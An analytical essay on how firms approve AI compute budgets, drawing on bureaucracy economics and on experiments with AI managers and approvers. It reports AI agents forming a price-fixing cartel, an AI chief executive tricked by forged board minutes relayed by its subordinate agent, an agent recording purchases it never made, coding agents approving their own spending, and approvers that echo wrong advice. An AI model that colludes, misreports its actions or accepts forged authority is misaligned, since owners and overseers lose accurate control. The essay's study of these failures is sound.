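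Apple's savings are uncertain too. Some employees told Gurman that few people had been using the full $300, and a limit doesn't reduce spending if nobody reaches it. Meanwhile, Shibu (2026) reports in *Apple Is Reportedly Slashing AI Budgets. Here's Why Employees Are Worried* that Apple's research and development spending rose 32% in fiscal year 2026, to $45.8 billion, because of higher infrastructure and AI costs. Apple's leaders may well want that growth, so the figures show only that a company's total spending can rise while it restricts many small budgets.

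Some advertising agencies raise their AI spending limits when staff can justify it. Digiday reports that a Brainlabs employee who reaches the limit goes through the work with a department head, who moves the employee up to the next spending tier if the work is good. Roast raises individual limits at busy times. PMG may suggest a different AI model instead of granting a larger budget. In each case the agency can review the request before paying for more, as the objection requires. But the Brainlabs department head reviews only one person's work at a time. If everyone in the department did good work, everyone would move up a tier without anyone having decided that the department should spend that much. Dept, another agency, sets a limit for each team, which colleagues share.

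### Bureaus and the legislatures that fund them

Economists and political scientists have had a version of this dispute about government. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen argued that government bureaus obtain larger budgets than the public interest warrants, even though a legislature votes on the money. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, set out his model to criticize it. In the model, the legislature values each extra unit of a service a little less than the one before. The bureau wants the largest budget it can get, and only the bureau knows what the service costs. The legislature reveals the most it would pay for each amount of service, and the bureau picks any amount for which the budget covers its costs.

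Suppose that Q units of the service are worth 20Q − Q² to the legislature and cost the bureau 4Q + Q², both in millions of dollars. The gap between value and cost is widest at 4 units, which are worth $64 million and cost $32 million. Niskanen's bureau supplies 8 units, which are worth $96 million and cost the same amount, so the legislature gains nothing.

Miller and Moe object that a legislature behaves irrationally if it tells the bureau its valuations and lets the bureau choose. In their model, a committee, which shares the legislature's preferences, pays a flat price per unit of service. They compare a committee that reveals its demand with one that hides it. Their formulas give the following results with the numbers above.

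| How the budget is settled | Units of service | Budget | Cost to the bureau | Legislature's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau picks any budget the legislature would accept (Niskanen) | 8 | $96m | $96m | $0 |
| Flat price, and the bureau knows the legislature's demand | 5 | $50m | $45m | $25m |
| Flat price, and the bureau doesn't know the demand | 4 | $32m | $32m | $32m |

In the last case, the bureau must first state how much it would supply at each price. Whatever the price is, the bureau gets its largest budget by supplying as much as it can without a loss, so it does best by reporting its costs truthfully. The committee then chooses the right amount.

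Niskanen's defence was that the committees overseeing bureaus want more of the service than the legislature does, and that they present the full legislature with a single budget to accept or reject. Miller and Moe reply that, if so, the legislature is mostly to blame, since it organizes its own committees. They also show that under other conditions government can end up too small.

Later models gave the people who control the budget more ways to resist. *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1985) describes politicians who are "neither passive nor omniscient". These politicians expect the bureau to mislead them, so they monitor it, and even imperfect monitoring reduces the deception. In *Stacking the Deck* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1987), officials skew the design of the options they put forward, but their superior can reject poor proposals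 and ask other specialists for new ones.

All of this supports the approver objection, but the bureaus in these models have goals of their own. Bendor and Moe (1985) summarize Niskanen's officials as valuing larger budgets and perhaps slack. The units in the example firm need not want large budgets. A unit granted 110 hours has no reason to hide its costs or lobby the director for more, so refusing should be easier for her than for a legislature. But defences against deception would not help her, because the units aren't deceiving her. Monitoring would confirm that each unit's hours help its task, and hiding the total she would accept wouldn't lower any request, since the units never took that total into account. Charging for each hour would still work, and so would asking someone other than the units for an alternative plan.

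### Why a veto is weaker than control

The objection depends on the director being able to set any total she likes. If she can only accept or refuse what reaches her, she has less power. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled this limit using voters. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a level of public spending, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level, such as zero or last year's amount, which the official does not control. Each voter compares the proposal only with the fall-back, and so accepts anything at least as good, however far it is from the amount that voter would have chosen.

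The setter in the model seeks the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal point out that the setter can be sincere, like a school superintendent who believes schooling matters a great deal to the community.

Suppose the director wants 10,500 GPU-hours, because a reserve that the units share can be smaller than a hundred separate ones. The managers bring her a single plan for the week. If she refuses it, the firm has only the 9,000 hours it has already contracted for. She dislikes a shortfall and an excess of the same size equally. Refusing would leave her 1,500 hours short, so she accepts any plan up to 12,000 hours, which is 1,500 over. She rejects 13,000, which is 2,500 over. The most she will accept therefore depends on how many hours the firm would have if she refused.

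| Hours left if she refuses | Shortfall from 10,500 | Largest total she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,500 | 0 | 10,500 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 11,000 |
| 9,000 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| 8,000 | 2,500 | 13,000 |
| 0 | 10,500 | 21,000 |

The approver wants 10,500 hours in every row. The worse the outcome of refusing, the more she will approve. If refusing left 8,000 hours, she would approve the full 13,000.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge, which must be destroyed to build the new one. The worse the old bridge is, the larger the budget voters will approve to replace it, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win a majority for a budget that every voter would prefer to reduce.

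A rule that looks strict can therefore weaken the approver. Going beyond their formal model, Romer and Rosenthal warn against making agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years. Nobody would let an essential programme lapse, so the threat of a zero budget may help the agency. The same caution applies to grants that expire. Expiry keeps an excess from continuing by default, but if the director has to renew all the grants as one package, refusing it would leave no grants at all.

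The model's limits mostly favour the objection. If the director can answer a plan for 12,000 hours with "10,500", she isn't facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer. She always has the right to answer this way, but to use it well she has to know which 1,500 hours to remove, or trust someone else to know.

No one in the example firm aims for the largest total that will pass. The managers only add up what the units request. The person at the top would accept any total between 9,000 and 12,000 hours, so her veto would block 13,000 but does not steer the firm towards 10,500.

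Romer and Rosenthal also consider only a single vote, but the director sees the same managers every week. She loses nothing that week by refusing 12,000 hours, because she dislikes 9,000 just as much. If she refuses 11,000, she is 1,500 hours short for a week when she could have been 500 over, which by her own measure is a loss of 1,000 hours. If the managers then propose 10,500 every week, she recovers the loss in two weeks. A director who is willing to refuse once or twice can do much better than the results in the table, provided the firm can survive a week on 9,000 hours.

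The paper itself also offers little evidence for the model. It proposes a test using school districts in Oregon, where the law allowed each district to raise a certain amount without a vote. That amount was based on the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. Under the model, districts with a low 1916 base, and so a worse fall-back, should now spend more than similar districts with a high one. The test was still in development in 1978.

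### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) addresses the kind of difficulty the director has in deciding which 1,500 hours to remove. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can have formal authority without real authority because a subordinate often knows more. The paper's examples include shareholders with little control over the board, a board that top executives may dominate, and executives who "rubber-stamp" their divisions' projects.

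In their model a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one project would be very bad for the principal. She makes some effort to find out which is which, and succeeds with probability E. The agent succeeds with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth B. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends the project that he prefers, and she accepts it, because it is worth something to her and a blind choice could be a disaster. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected gain is

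EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her own effort.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6 and the agent finds the answer 90% of the time. If she finds it 20% of the time, she makes the choice in 20% of cases, the agent effectively makes it in 72%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act. Her expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is about 63. If she investigated enough to find the answer half the time, her gain would rise to 77. The extra investigation is worthwhile only if it costs her less than about 14. Otherwise, she does better to go on accepting most of what the agent recommends.

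Aghion and Tirole give the agent private benefits, such as perks or better career prospects, which the example firm's units don't need to have. But they note that α may also depend on whether the agent's activity affects other agents who work for the principal. Premise 2 describes such a case, because a unit's request leaves out what the hours are worth to other units. The request that suits the unit is therefore worth less to the director than another could be.

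A director may approve a bad total because she has judged, correctly, that finding a better one would cost more than it saved, so the total alone does not prove consent or negligence. With hours worth $5 elsewhere, the example firm loses about $3,300 a week by granting each unit 130 hours instead of 110. If working out a better allocation would take $4,000 of her time every week, she serves the owners best by approving the total, even though the firm would still hold more hours than they would choose if they knew everything.

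The objector can answer that the person at the top doesn't need to investigate every week. An investigation that cost $20,000 and led to a standing limit would pay for itself in about six weeks. Because the units in the example are all alike, she could also set the limit at 110 hours for each of them without reading any messages. This answer is convincing for a firm with stable, similar work, but much weaker if tasks differ and change every few weeks. The limit would then be out of date before the investigation had paid for itself, and a uniform cut would take hours from units that need them.

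Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when the boss keeps the formal right to decide. The boss may have too many activities to look into, or a decision may be too urgent for a thorough check. A boss may also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, and small buffers are unlikely to seem important. Losing control does have a benefit, because agents who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects. This benefit may be smaller with AI units, which don't necessarily work less hard when a manager overrules them.

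### What the objection needs

The approver objection is right about any organization whose top-level approver meets four conditions. In such an organization, 13,000 hours would be the director's choice or her fault. If any condition is not met, she may, without being careless, approve a total she would never have chosen.

1. She sees the total. A limit for each person or tool does not tell anyone what the sum will be, and an AI manager may have granted many of the hours before any figure reaches her.
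2. She can judge it. The number 13,000 means little to her unless she knows roughly what the last 2,000 hours produce and what else the firm could do with the money.
3. She can afford to refuse. If refusal would leave the firm far short of what it needs, she will accept a large excess to avoid the shortfall.
4. She can take grants back. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, if the fall-back is already higher than most voters want, the official proposes nothing lower and spending stays where it is. If refusing a plan leaves last week's 12,000 hours in place, the director can refuse every plan she receives and never get down to 10,500.

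## When AI managers do the approving

In the example firm, AI managers read the hundred requests, grant the hours and send the director ten totals. Her control over the firm's total therefore depends on how the managers apply her instructions and what they report back. Both can go wrong even if every agent does its job honestly.

### Control lost between levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, measured this loss with a number, α, the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. It lies between 0 and 1. If it is the same at every step, a firm with n levels carries out

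αⁿ⁻¹

of what the person at the top intends. The example firm has three levels: the director, the managers and the units. If α is 0.9, the units' work reflects 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the director's intentions. A fourth level would reduce that to 73%.

Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a message along a line. In a similar demonstration, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognizable cat. Bartlett noted that people in such chains may feel satisfied that they have passed on everything important.

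Williamson concluded that some control is lost even if subordinates fully share their superior's aims, and more if they don't. His account can therefore apply to agents with no aims of their own. Suppose the director writes, "Hold spare hours only where a delay would be expensive." A manager tells its units to avoid expensive delays and keep spare hours reasonable, and a unit asks for 130 hours. Each step is defensible, but the director's limit on where to hold spare hours has been lost.

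In Williamson's model, loss of control eventually stops a firm from growing. If each manager has ten subordinates, a new level multiplies the workforce by 10 but output by only 10α. Suppose a worker who follows the owners' intentions perfectly brings in $100, and each worker costs $60 including a share of the managers' pay. With α at 0.9, profit is highest at five levels and 10,000 workers, because adding a sixth would reduce what each worker brings in to $59, less than the worker costs. With α at 0.8, profit is highest at three levels and 100 workers.

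This limit works only if the owners can see the loss in their accounts. Excess GPU-hours may not show up there as a failure of control, because a team with 1,300 hours finishes its work on time.

Requests can also grow as they pass up through management. Suppose each unit needs 100 hours, and the unit, its team leader and the team's manager each add 10% for safety. The request grows from 100 hours to 110, then 121, then 133. Across a hundred units, the director would receive a request for about 13,300 hours, slightly more than in the original example, although nobody added more than 10%. The second and third margins mostly cover risks that the first already covers, but the director can't see that from the final figure.

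AI managers could avoid much of this distortion. The people in Bartlett's experiments had only their memories, but software can forward a unit's original message word for word, along with every change that a manager made to the number. A director who cannot read a hundred messages will still need a summary, though, and it will leave out some of the original.

### Managers who side with their units

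A supervisor may also have a reason to keep information from the top, as Tirole (1985) showed in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor because she cannot tell how difficult a worker's job is. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence. If it shows that the job is easy, the owner will expect more output for the same pay, so the worker can offer the supervisor a favour for claiming to have found nothing.

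To prevent this deal, the owner has to reward the supervisor for producing the evidence at least as much as the worker would for hiding it. Tirole argued that such coalitions can considerably reduce supervisors' effort and communication within the organization.

In the example firm, the evidence might be a usage log showing that 110 hours are enough for a unit in most weeks. An AI manager has no obvious use for a bribe, but the way the director judges it can also discourage it from reporting the log. Suppose she scores managers on their teams' delays. If hours are worth $5 elsewhere, cutting ten units from 130 hours each to 110 saves the firm $1,000 a week and causes about $670 of delay. The firm gains about $330, but the manager's score gets worse. A manager that tries to improve its score will approve 130 hours and have no reason to mention the log.

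Tirole's remedy applies easily to AI managers. If the director also credits the manager with $5 for every hour it releases, the manager scores highest by approving the same 110 hours that she would choose. She has to set that credit correctly, because if it is too high, managers will refuse hours that the units should have.

*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that an owner can prevent collusion by giving middle managers more discretion, as well as by binding them with strict rules, provided that the collusion harms the organization and takes place when some of the parties know things that others don't. This may not help much with AI managers whose bias comes from a badly designed score rather than a secret deal.

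AI agents sometimes make deals with one another. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI-run businesses, in which several agents each ran a vending machine at the same location. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. But these agents were competitors trying to increase their own profits, so the simulation is weak evidence of whether an AI manager would make a deal with a unit it supervises.

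### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A firm could respond by requiring several approvals. Suppose that three reviewers check each request in turn, and each would stop half of the unjustified ones. If their errors are independent, the share that passes all three is

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

If all three reviewers make mistakes on the same requests, the second and third stop nothing that the first missed, and half of the unjustified requests get through, as they would with a single reviewer.

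The example firm's requests include 2,000 hours too many when hours are worth $5 elsewhere. On average, three independent reviewers would let 250 of those hours through, while three reviewers with identical errors would let through 1,000. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would halve the 250 but leave the 1,000 unchanged.

Averages may mislead here, because the hundred units all ask for the same amount and give the same reason. A reviewer that accepts the argument from one unit will probably accept it from all of them. In a given week, the reviewer could approve all 2,000 hours or none.

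Reviewers are likely to share errors if they run on the same model, follow the same instructions or rely on the same account of the facts. An experiment at Anthropic met at least two of these conditions.

### A shopkeeper and its AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius, a modified version of Claude, ran the shop. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and handed out discounts indiscriminately. For the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius in one message that all financial decisions required Cash's approval.

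After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, so someone who tracked only discounts would have thought Cash was stricter than it was.

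The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suggested that this may have happened despite Cash. It noted that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. In one case, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

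The experiment can't show how much of this came from the shared model. Anthropic changed several other things during the same phase and didn't run a comparison with a chief executive built on a different model. It also didn't report how many of Cash's approvals were mistakes, so an approval rate of nearly 90% doesn't by itself prove that Cash was a bad approver. The requests also concerned customers' bills, and a model trained to be helpful may be more generous to a customer who complains than to a unit that asks for more compute.

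Anthropic had more success with procedures. It told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery dates. It also gave custom merchandise to a separate agent with a clearly different job, and many of that agent's products made a decent profit. Better prompts later reduced the unwise discounts.

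The Wall Street Journal tested the same pair of agents in its newsroom, and the journalist Joanna Stern wrote about the result. A reporter gave Claudius forged minutes in which the company's board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who discussed it with Claudius and then accepted the decision. Everything in the machine became free.

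Cash had learned about the limits of its own authority from the agent it was supposed to supervise. A manager in the example firm would be in a similar position if its only information about a task came from the unit asking for hours. Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius may have failed because it had too much text to track, and Anthropic said that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than those it offers customers.

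Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, running shops and cafés in which a lead agent acts as chief executive over sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the original vending machine business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." But when about 25 Fortune journalists sent orders to one of the company's agents, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A manager who relied on those records would have approved further spending based on false information.

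Two months later, one of the shops was doing less well. Its balance had fallen from $100,000 to about $61,000 in five months, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic's Claude AI Model Fires Human Worker for 1st Time* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Time report. The researchers named overly lenient management as one possible cause. Claude had written a staff handbook and then lost it from its limited working memory, so for a long time it didn't notice that an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. An AI manager could lose a spending rule in the same way. Neither account gives the rate at which the lead agents refused requests from their own sub-agents, which would be the most useful figure for comparing them with Cash.

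### Coding agents and separate approvers

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* measured approval decisions more directly. Ramp sells spending controls to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that agents should not control their own spending. But the study gives enough detail for readers to check some of its claims.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 fix software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks. The agent could use 50,000 tokens per task and needed approval to use more. At first, the researchers showed the agent a running count of its remaining tokens. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Token use and success rates hardly changed, even when the researchers graded agents on how few tokens they used. The researchers then added a tool for requesting a larger budget, but the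 agents never used it in more than 5,000 turns.

Agents like these would make no requests for a firm to add up. They would work until they hit a limit. The example firm's units do make requests, because the firm has told them to estimate their needs every week.

Next, the researchers made the agent choose whether to continue when it ran out of tokens. The agent approved more spending for itself 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both options neutrally. Changing a few words moved the approval rate by 18 percentage points, even though the state of the work was the same.

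Ramp offers two explanations. One is that the agent was judging its own work. The study cites research by Khullar and colleagues in which models judged the same actions more leniently when those actions appeared as their own earlier output. The other is that the agent had been told to finish the task, so refusing itself more tokens would have meant failing.

Ramp then gave the decision to a separate model, which saw the task and a record of the work so far, including the files changed and tests run, but not the coding agent's opinion of its progress. An approval scored 1 point if the task went on to succeed and 0 if it failed. A refusal always scored half a point, so the approver did best by approving only when the chance of success was above 50%.

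The researchers tested six models on 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more tokens and half of which would not. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model approved each kind of task when it had only the record of the work. The other columns show the percentage of all its decisions that were correct, with and without a short recommendation from "a colleague".

| Approver | Approved, would succeed | Approved, would fail | Correct, no advice | Correct, good advice | Correct, bad advice |
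|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 60% | 49% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 52% | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 48% | 55% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 38% | 67% | 90% | 34% |

Ramp's figures don't fit its claim that four of the six models approved in almost every case. The first two columns imply that each model approved between 53% and 59% of the tasks overall. A model that approved nearly everything would have approved nearly all of the tasks that were going to fail, but the highest approval rate for those tasks was 60%. The models' main weakness was that they could not tell good work from bad.

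This changes what the study implies about hoarding. An approver that grants 55 requests when it should grant 50 overspends only slightly, although much of the money goes to the wrong tasks. The overspending would grow if units could ask again after a refusal. About half the units whose tasks were going to fail would get approval on the first attempt, and if each decision were independent, about three-quarters would have it by the second.

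GPT-5.4 did the coding and was also the least accurate approver, with 49% correct. This is consistent with a model missing its own mistakes, but the evidence is weak because, with only 100 tasks, the figure could easily be off by five points either way.

The results with advice are more worrying for a chain of managers. When the colleague's recommendation was wrong, four of the six models followed it at least 80% of the time. A warning that the advice might be mistaken helped only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Advice barely affected its decisions, but it wasn't very accurate without advice either.

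Suppose the first of three reviewers approves half of the unjustified requests and forwards them with a recommendation to approve. If the other two reviewers follow wrong advice 80% of the time, the share that passes all three is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%, compared with 12.5% if each reviewer judged independently and approved half. This could happen even if the reviewers ran on different models. The 32% is only a rough estimate because Ramp's figures combine wrong advice to approve with wrong advice to refuse. A firm can easily reduce the problem by sending each reviewer the evidence without the previous verdict.

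Requiring independent reviewers to agree also blocks more good tasks. On average, Ramp's approvers passed 63% of the tasks that would succeed and 48% of those that would fail. If three such approvers judged independently and all had to agree, they would pass only about 25% of the good tasks and about 11% of the failing ones.

### What an AI approver can do well

Despite these errors, an AI manager has an advantage over any director because it can read every request in full, along with the unit's logs, every week. A human approver with a hundred requests will skim or approve most of them.

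When the researchers ran a version of the test that told Ramp's approvers the actual probability that each task would succeed, all six models also decided correctly on all 100 tasks. They could evidently compare a probability with the half point they would get for refusing, but they had trouble working out the probability from a record of unfinished work.

The researchers could supply these probabilities because they already knew how the runs had turned out. A firm's managers cannot know the outcome in advance, but they can record how often similar requests led to success. These records have to be fairly specific. When the researchers told the models only that about half of all tasks succeed, accuracy ranged from 52% to 62%, about the same as before. At fifty-fifty odds, approving and refusing have the same expected score, so the information gave the models no reason to prefer either.

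The example firm is an easier case because its units' needs follow a known pattern. A manager with the units' usage logs could work out how much delay each additional ten hours would prevent. If it also knew that an hour was worth $5 elsewhere, it would stop at 110 hours. Ten managers could do this for all hundred units every week without the director reading any messages.

The managers could not work out the $5 an hour from the units' logs. The half point for a refusal served the same purpose in Ramp's test, because it was what the approver gave up by saying yes, and the researchers had chosen that number. The firm's director would have to choose the $5. If she told her managers that an hour was worth $2 when it was worth $5, all ten would correctly apply the wrong price and approve 130 hours for every unit. The total would return to 13,000 hours, but she could correct the mistake by changing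 one number.

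## How much of the total one human approver can check

The director could take approval back from the AI managers and read every request herself. Suppose each of the hundred units requests 26 GPU-hours every working day, or 130 a week. She would then receive 500 requests a week. At three minutes each, reading them would take 25 hours, well over half of a 40-hour week, and three minutes is little time to judge whether a test needs 26 GPU-hours or 22.

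The reading wouldn't pay for itself either. If an hour of her time is worth $160 to the firm, 25 hours a week cost $4,000, more than the roughly $3,300 she could save at $5 a GPU-hour. A firm with 200 units would need 50 hours of her time a week.

### Why requests use up attention

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (extracts in Conversable Economist, 2015). He compared information to rabbits, since whether a place has too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is for them to eat.

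Simon added that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. This is especially true of requests from AI units, which can write a well-argued page in seconds, while the director needs three minutes to read it. If the units get better at explaining their requests, she has more to read.

*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's example of a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind when a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently no one asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could handle more of them. A firm would make the same mistake if it gave its units a faster way to submit requests without giving the director more time to review them.

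Simon argued that a new computer or department reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Ten AI managers that read 500 requests and send the director ten figures would meet this condition, which is the main reason to let them approve requests even though they make errors.

The director could wait at least a day before approving any request, much as a careful buyer never signs anything in front of a salesman. People often can't refute a fast talker on the spot but find the flaw in the argument the next day. Waiting would help her judge each request better, but she would still have 500 to read.

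### Checking only some of the requests

A threshold lets requests below a certain size pass automatically, so the director reads only the larger ones. Every request here is for 26 hours. If she sets the threshold at 50 hours, all 13,000 hours pass without her review, and if she sets it at 20, she has to read all 500 requests. Requests can be this small even when the units aren't splitting them to avoid her, because work that arrives daily produces small requests. Thresholds save time when a few requests account for most of the hours. If 50 of the 500 made up 80% of the total, she could read those in two and a half hours.

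The approver would do better to apply the threshold to each unit's total for the week. With a threshold of 110 hours, a unit's first four requests bring it to 104, and only the fifth reaches her. She reads 100 requests in five hours and can grant each unit six hours instead of 26. But this works so well only because she already knew the right threshold was 110.

Accounting systems often direct attention in a similar way. *Attention and organizations*, a research survey by Jonaityte and Warglien, describes the "principle of exception", under which managers step in when figures are out of line. A report that flagged any unit asking for much more than the others would flag none of the hundred, since they all ask for the same buffer. The director would have to compare requests with actual use, and then the report would flag every unit.

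Jonaityte and Warglien also cite a 1954 study in which Simon and colleagues observed accounting departments in seven organizations. Managers used the figures partly as a score card, to see whether they were doing well or badly, and partly to decide which problems to look into. The firm's total of 13,000 hours can serve as a score if the director has a plan to compare it with, but it doesn't help her decide which hours to look into.

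Sampling means reading a random selection of requests. Reading 50 out of 500, for example, takes two and a half hours. Sampling often misses rare mistakes. If five of the 500 requests are badly wrong, a sample of 50 will miss all five about 59% of the time.

Sampling is much better at finding an excess that every request shares. Suppose the director picks ten requests and studies each for half an hour, using the unit's logs to estimate how much delay the last few hours requested prevented. If she knows that an hour is worth $5 elsewhere, she will find that each request is about four hours too large. Since the units are alike, she can infer that the 500 requests include about 2,000 hours too many. This takes five hours of her own time, and she can turn the result into a rule for all the units. But if she checks only whether the reasons are sound, she will approve all ten.

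Estimating the total excess is harder when tasks differ. If the excess typically varied by ten hours from one request to the next, the average from a sample of 50 would usually be off by about 1.4 hours per request, which adds up to about 700 hours across the firm. Studying those 50 requests for half an hour each would again take 25 hours.

Summaries would take the least of her time. If ten managers each sent her a page, she could read them all in under two hours at ten minutes a page. But each page would come from a team that wants the hours. Jonaityte and Warglien cite research showing that managers' initiatives can shape what top management pays attention to, and that subsidiaries can influence how much attention headquarters gives them. They also describe a 1958 study in which industrial executives noticed the parts of a situation that related to their own department's goals. Without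 meaning to mislead her, an AI manager could report accurately that its ten units had requested 1,300 hours for good reasons and finished every task on time, and never mention what the last 200 hours achieved.

Longer summaries wouldn't necessarily help. Caulfield reports that Martin Shubik, an economist who discussed Simon's paper in 1971, warned that it is easy to swindle people with financial details and footnotes they don't understand. The units aren't trying to swindle the director, but she would still struggle to find the excess in forty pages of accurate detail.

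She can instead decide what the summaries must include, such as how much each team used in the previous week and how much delay its last hundred hours prevented. Another discussant, the political scientist Karl Deutsch, argued that organizations need some redundancy so that a single bottleneck can't eliminate relevant information. In the example firm, an agent that reads the usage logs and never requests hours itself could write a second summary.

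### Waiting for complaints

The director could also approve everything and investigate only when someone complains. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) defends this approach for the US Congress, which has far more to supervise than she does. The paper distinguishes "police patrols" from "fire alarms", and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes its definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find violations of its goals and discourage new ones. It does this in annual budget hearings, for example, and the director's sampling is similar. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, accuse them of violating its goals and seek remedies.

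In 2014, for example, news organizations and an inspector general reported that veterans had waited a long time for medical care and that some had died while on waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms because patrols are costly and alarms shift the cost of monitoring to interest groups. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, summarizes them as concluding that the bureaucracy is highly accountable to Congress. This supports the approver objection, because it suggests that a director who reads almost nothing can still control her firm, as long as someone raises the alarm when the total is too high.

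A unit that receives 130 hours when 110 would do has no reason to complain. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast 2003) makes this point about officials who hand out benefits such as medical procedures or immigration permits, where people wrongly refused may complain but people wrongly approved keep quiet. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) compares the people affected by such decisions to students, who complain to the professor about unexpectedly low grades but never about unexpectedly high ones.

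A director who relies on complaints will hear only about grants that are too small, so complaints will never lead her to reduce the total. If ten units complain each week and she gives each of them ten more hours, the total rises by 100 hours a week.

Prendergast was more concerned that officials who fear an investigation may avoid complaints by giving people what they want. The AI managers might do the same if the director treated complaints as a sign of bad management. In his model, the best response is to ignore some justified complaints and investigate more of the cases in which nobody complains. The director would then spend part of her time on approvals that no one disputes.

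If the firm rents more compute whenever requests increase, no unit loses anything when another holds too much, so the other units have little reason to report it. The owners lose money, but they see only a bill, with nothing to show what it should have been.

A slowly rising total is also hard to notice because nothing dramatic happens, unlike in the veterans' case. Suppose requests grow by half a percent a week while the work stays the same. After a year the firm holds about 16,850 hours instead of 13,000, although no weekly rise exceeds 85 hours. An alarm set to go off when the total rises 2% in a week would not go off all year. An alarm set at 14,000 hours would go off in week 15, but someone has to choose that limit and resist raising it.

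Cameron and Gordon point out that candidates who challenge an incumbent have a strong incentive to find fault, and that their alarms can be very informative if voters can check the claims with almost no effort. The firm could give units a similar incentive by letting any unit that finds idle hours elsewhere use them, and usage logs would make such claims easy to check. However, about 93 of the hundred units have hours left over in an average week, so the director could receive about 93 reports, nearly all of them true. Cameron and Gordon describe a similar difficulty in the courts, where the Supreme Court may start to ignore a judge who dissents too often to alert it.

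### Single requests and whole plans

Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code has traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless users choose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of single permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. It also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

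Anthropic was justifying a product change that replaced most prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to present human review unfavourably. The figures also concern permission to take actions, not budgets.

A high approval rate may be correct. If 97% of requests are sound, an ideal approver will approve 97% of them, but so will someone who refuses 3% at random without reading any. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

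In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no harmful effect. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

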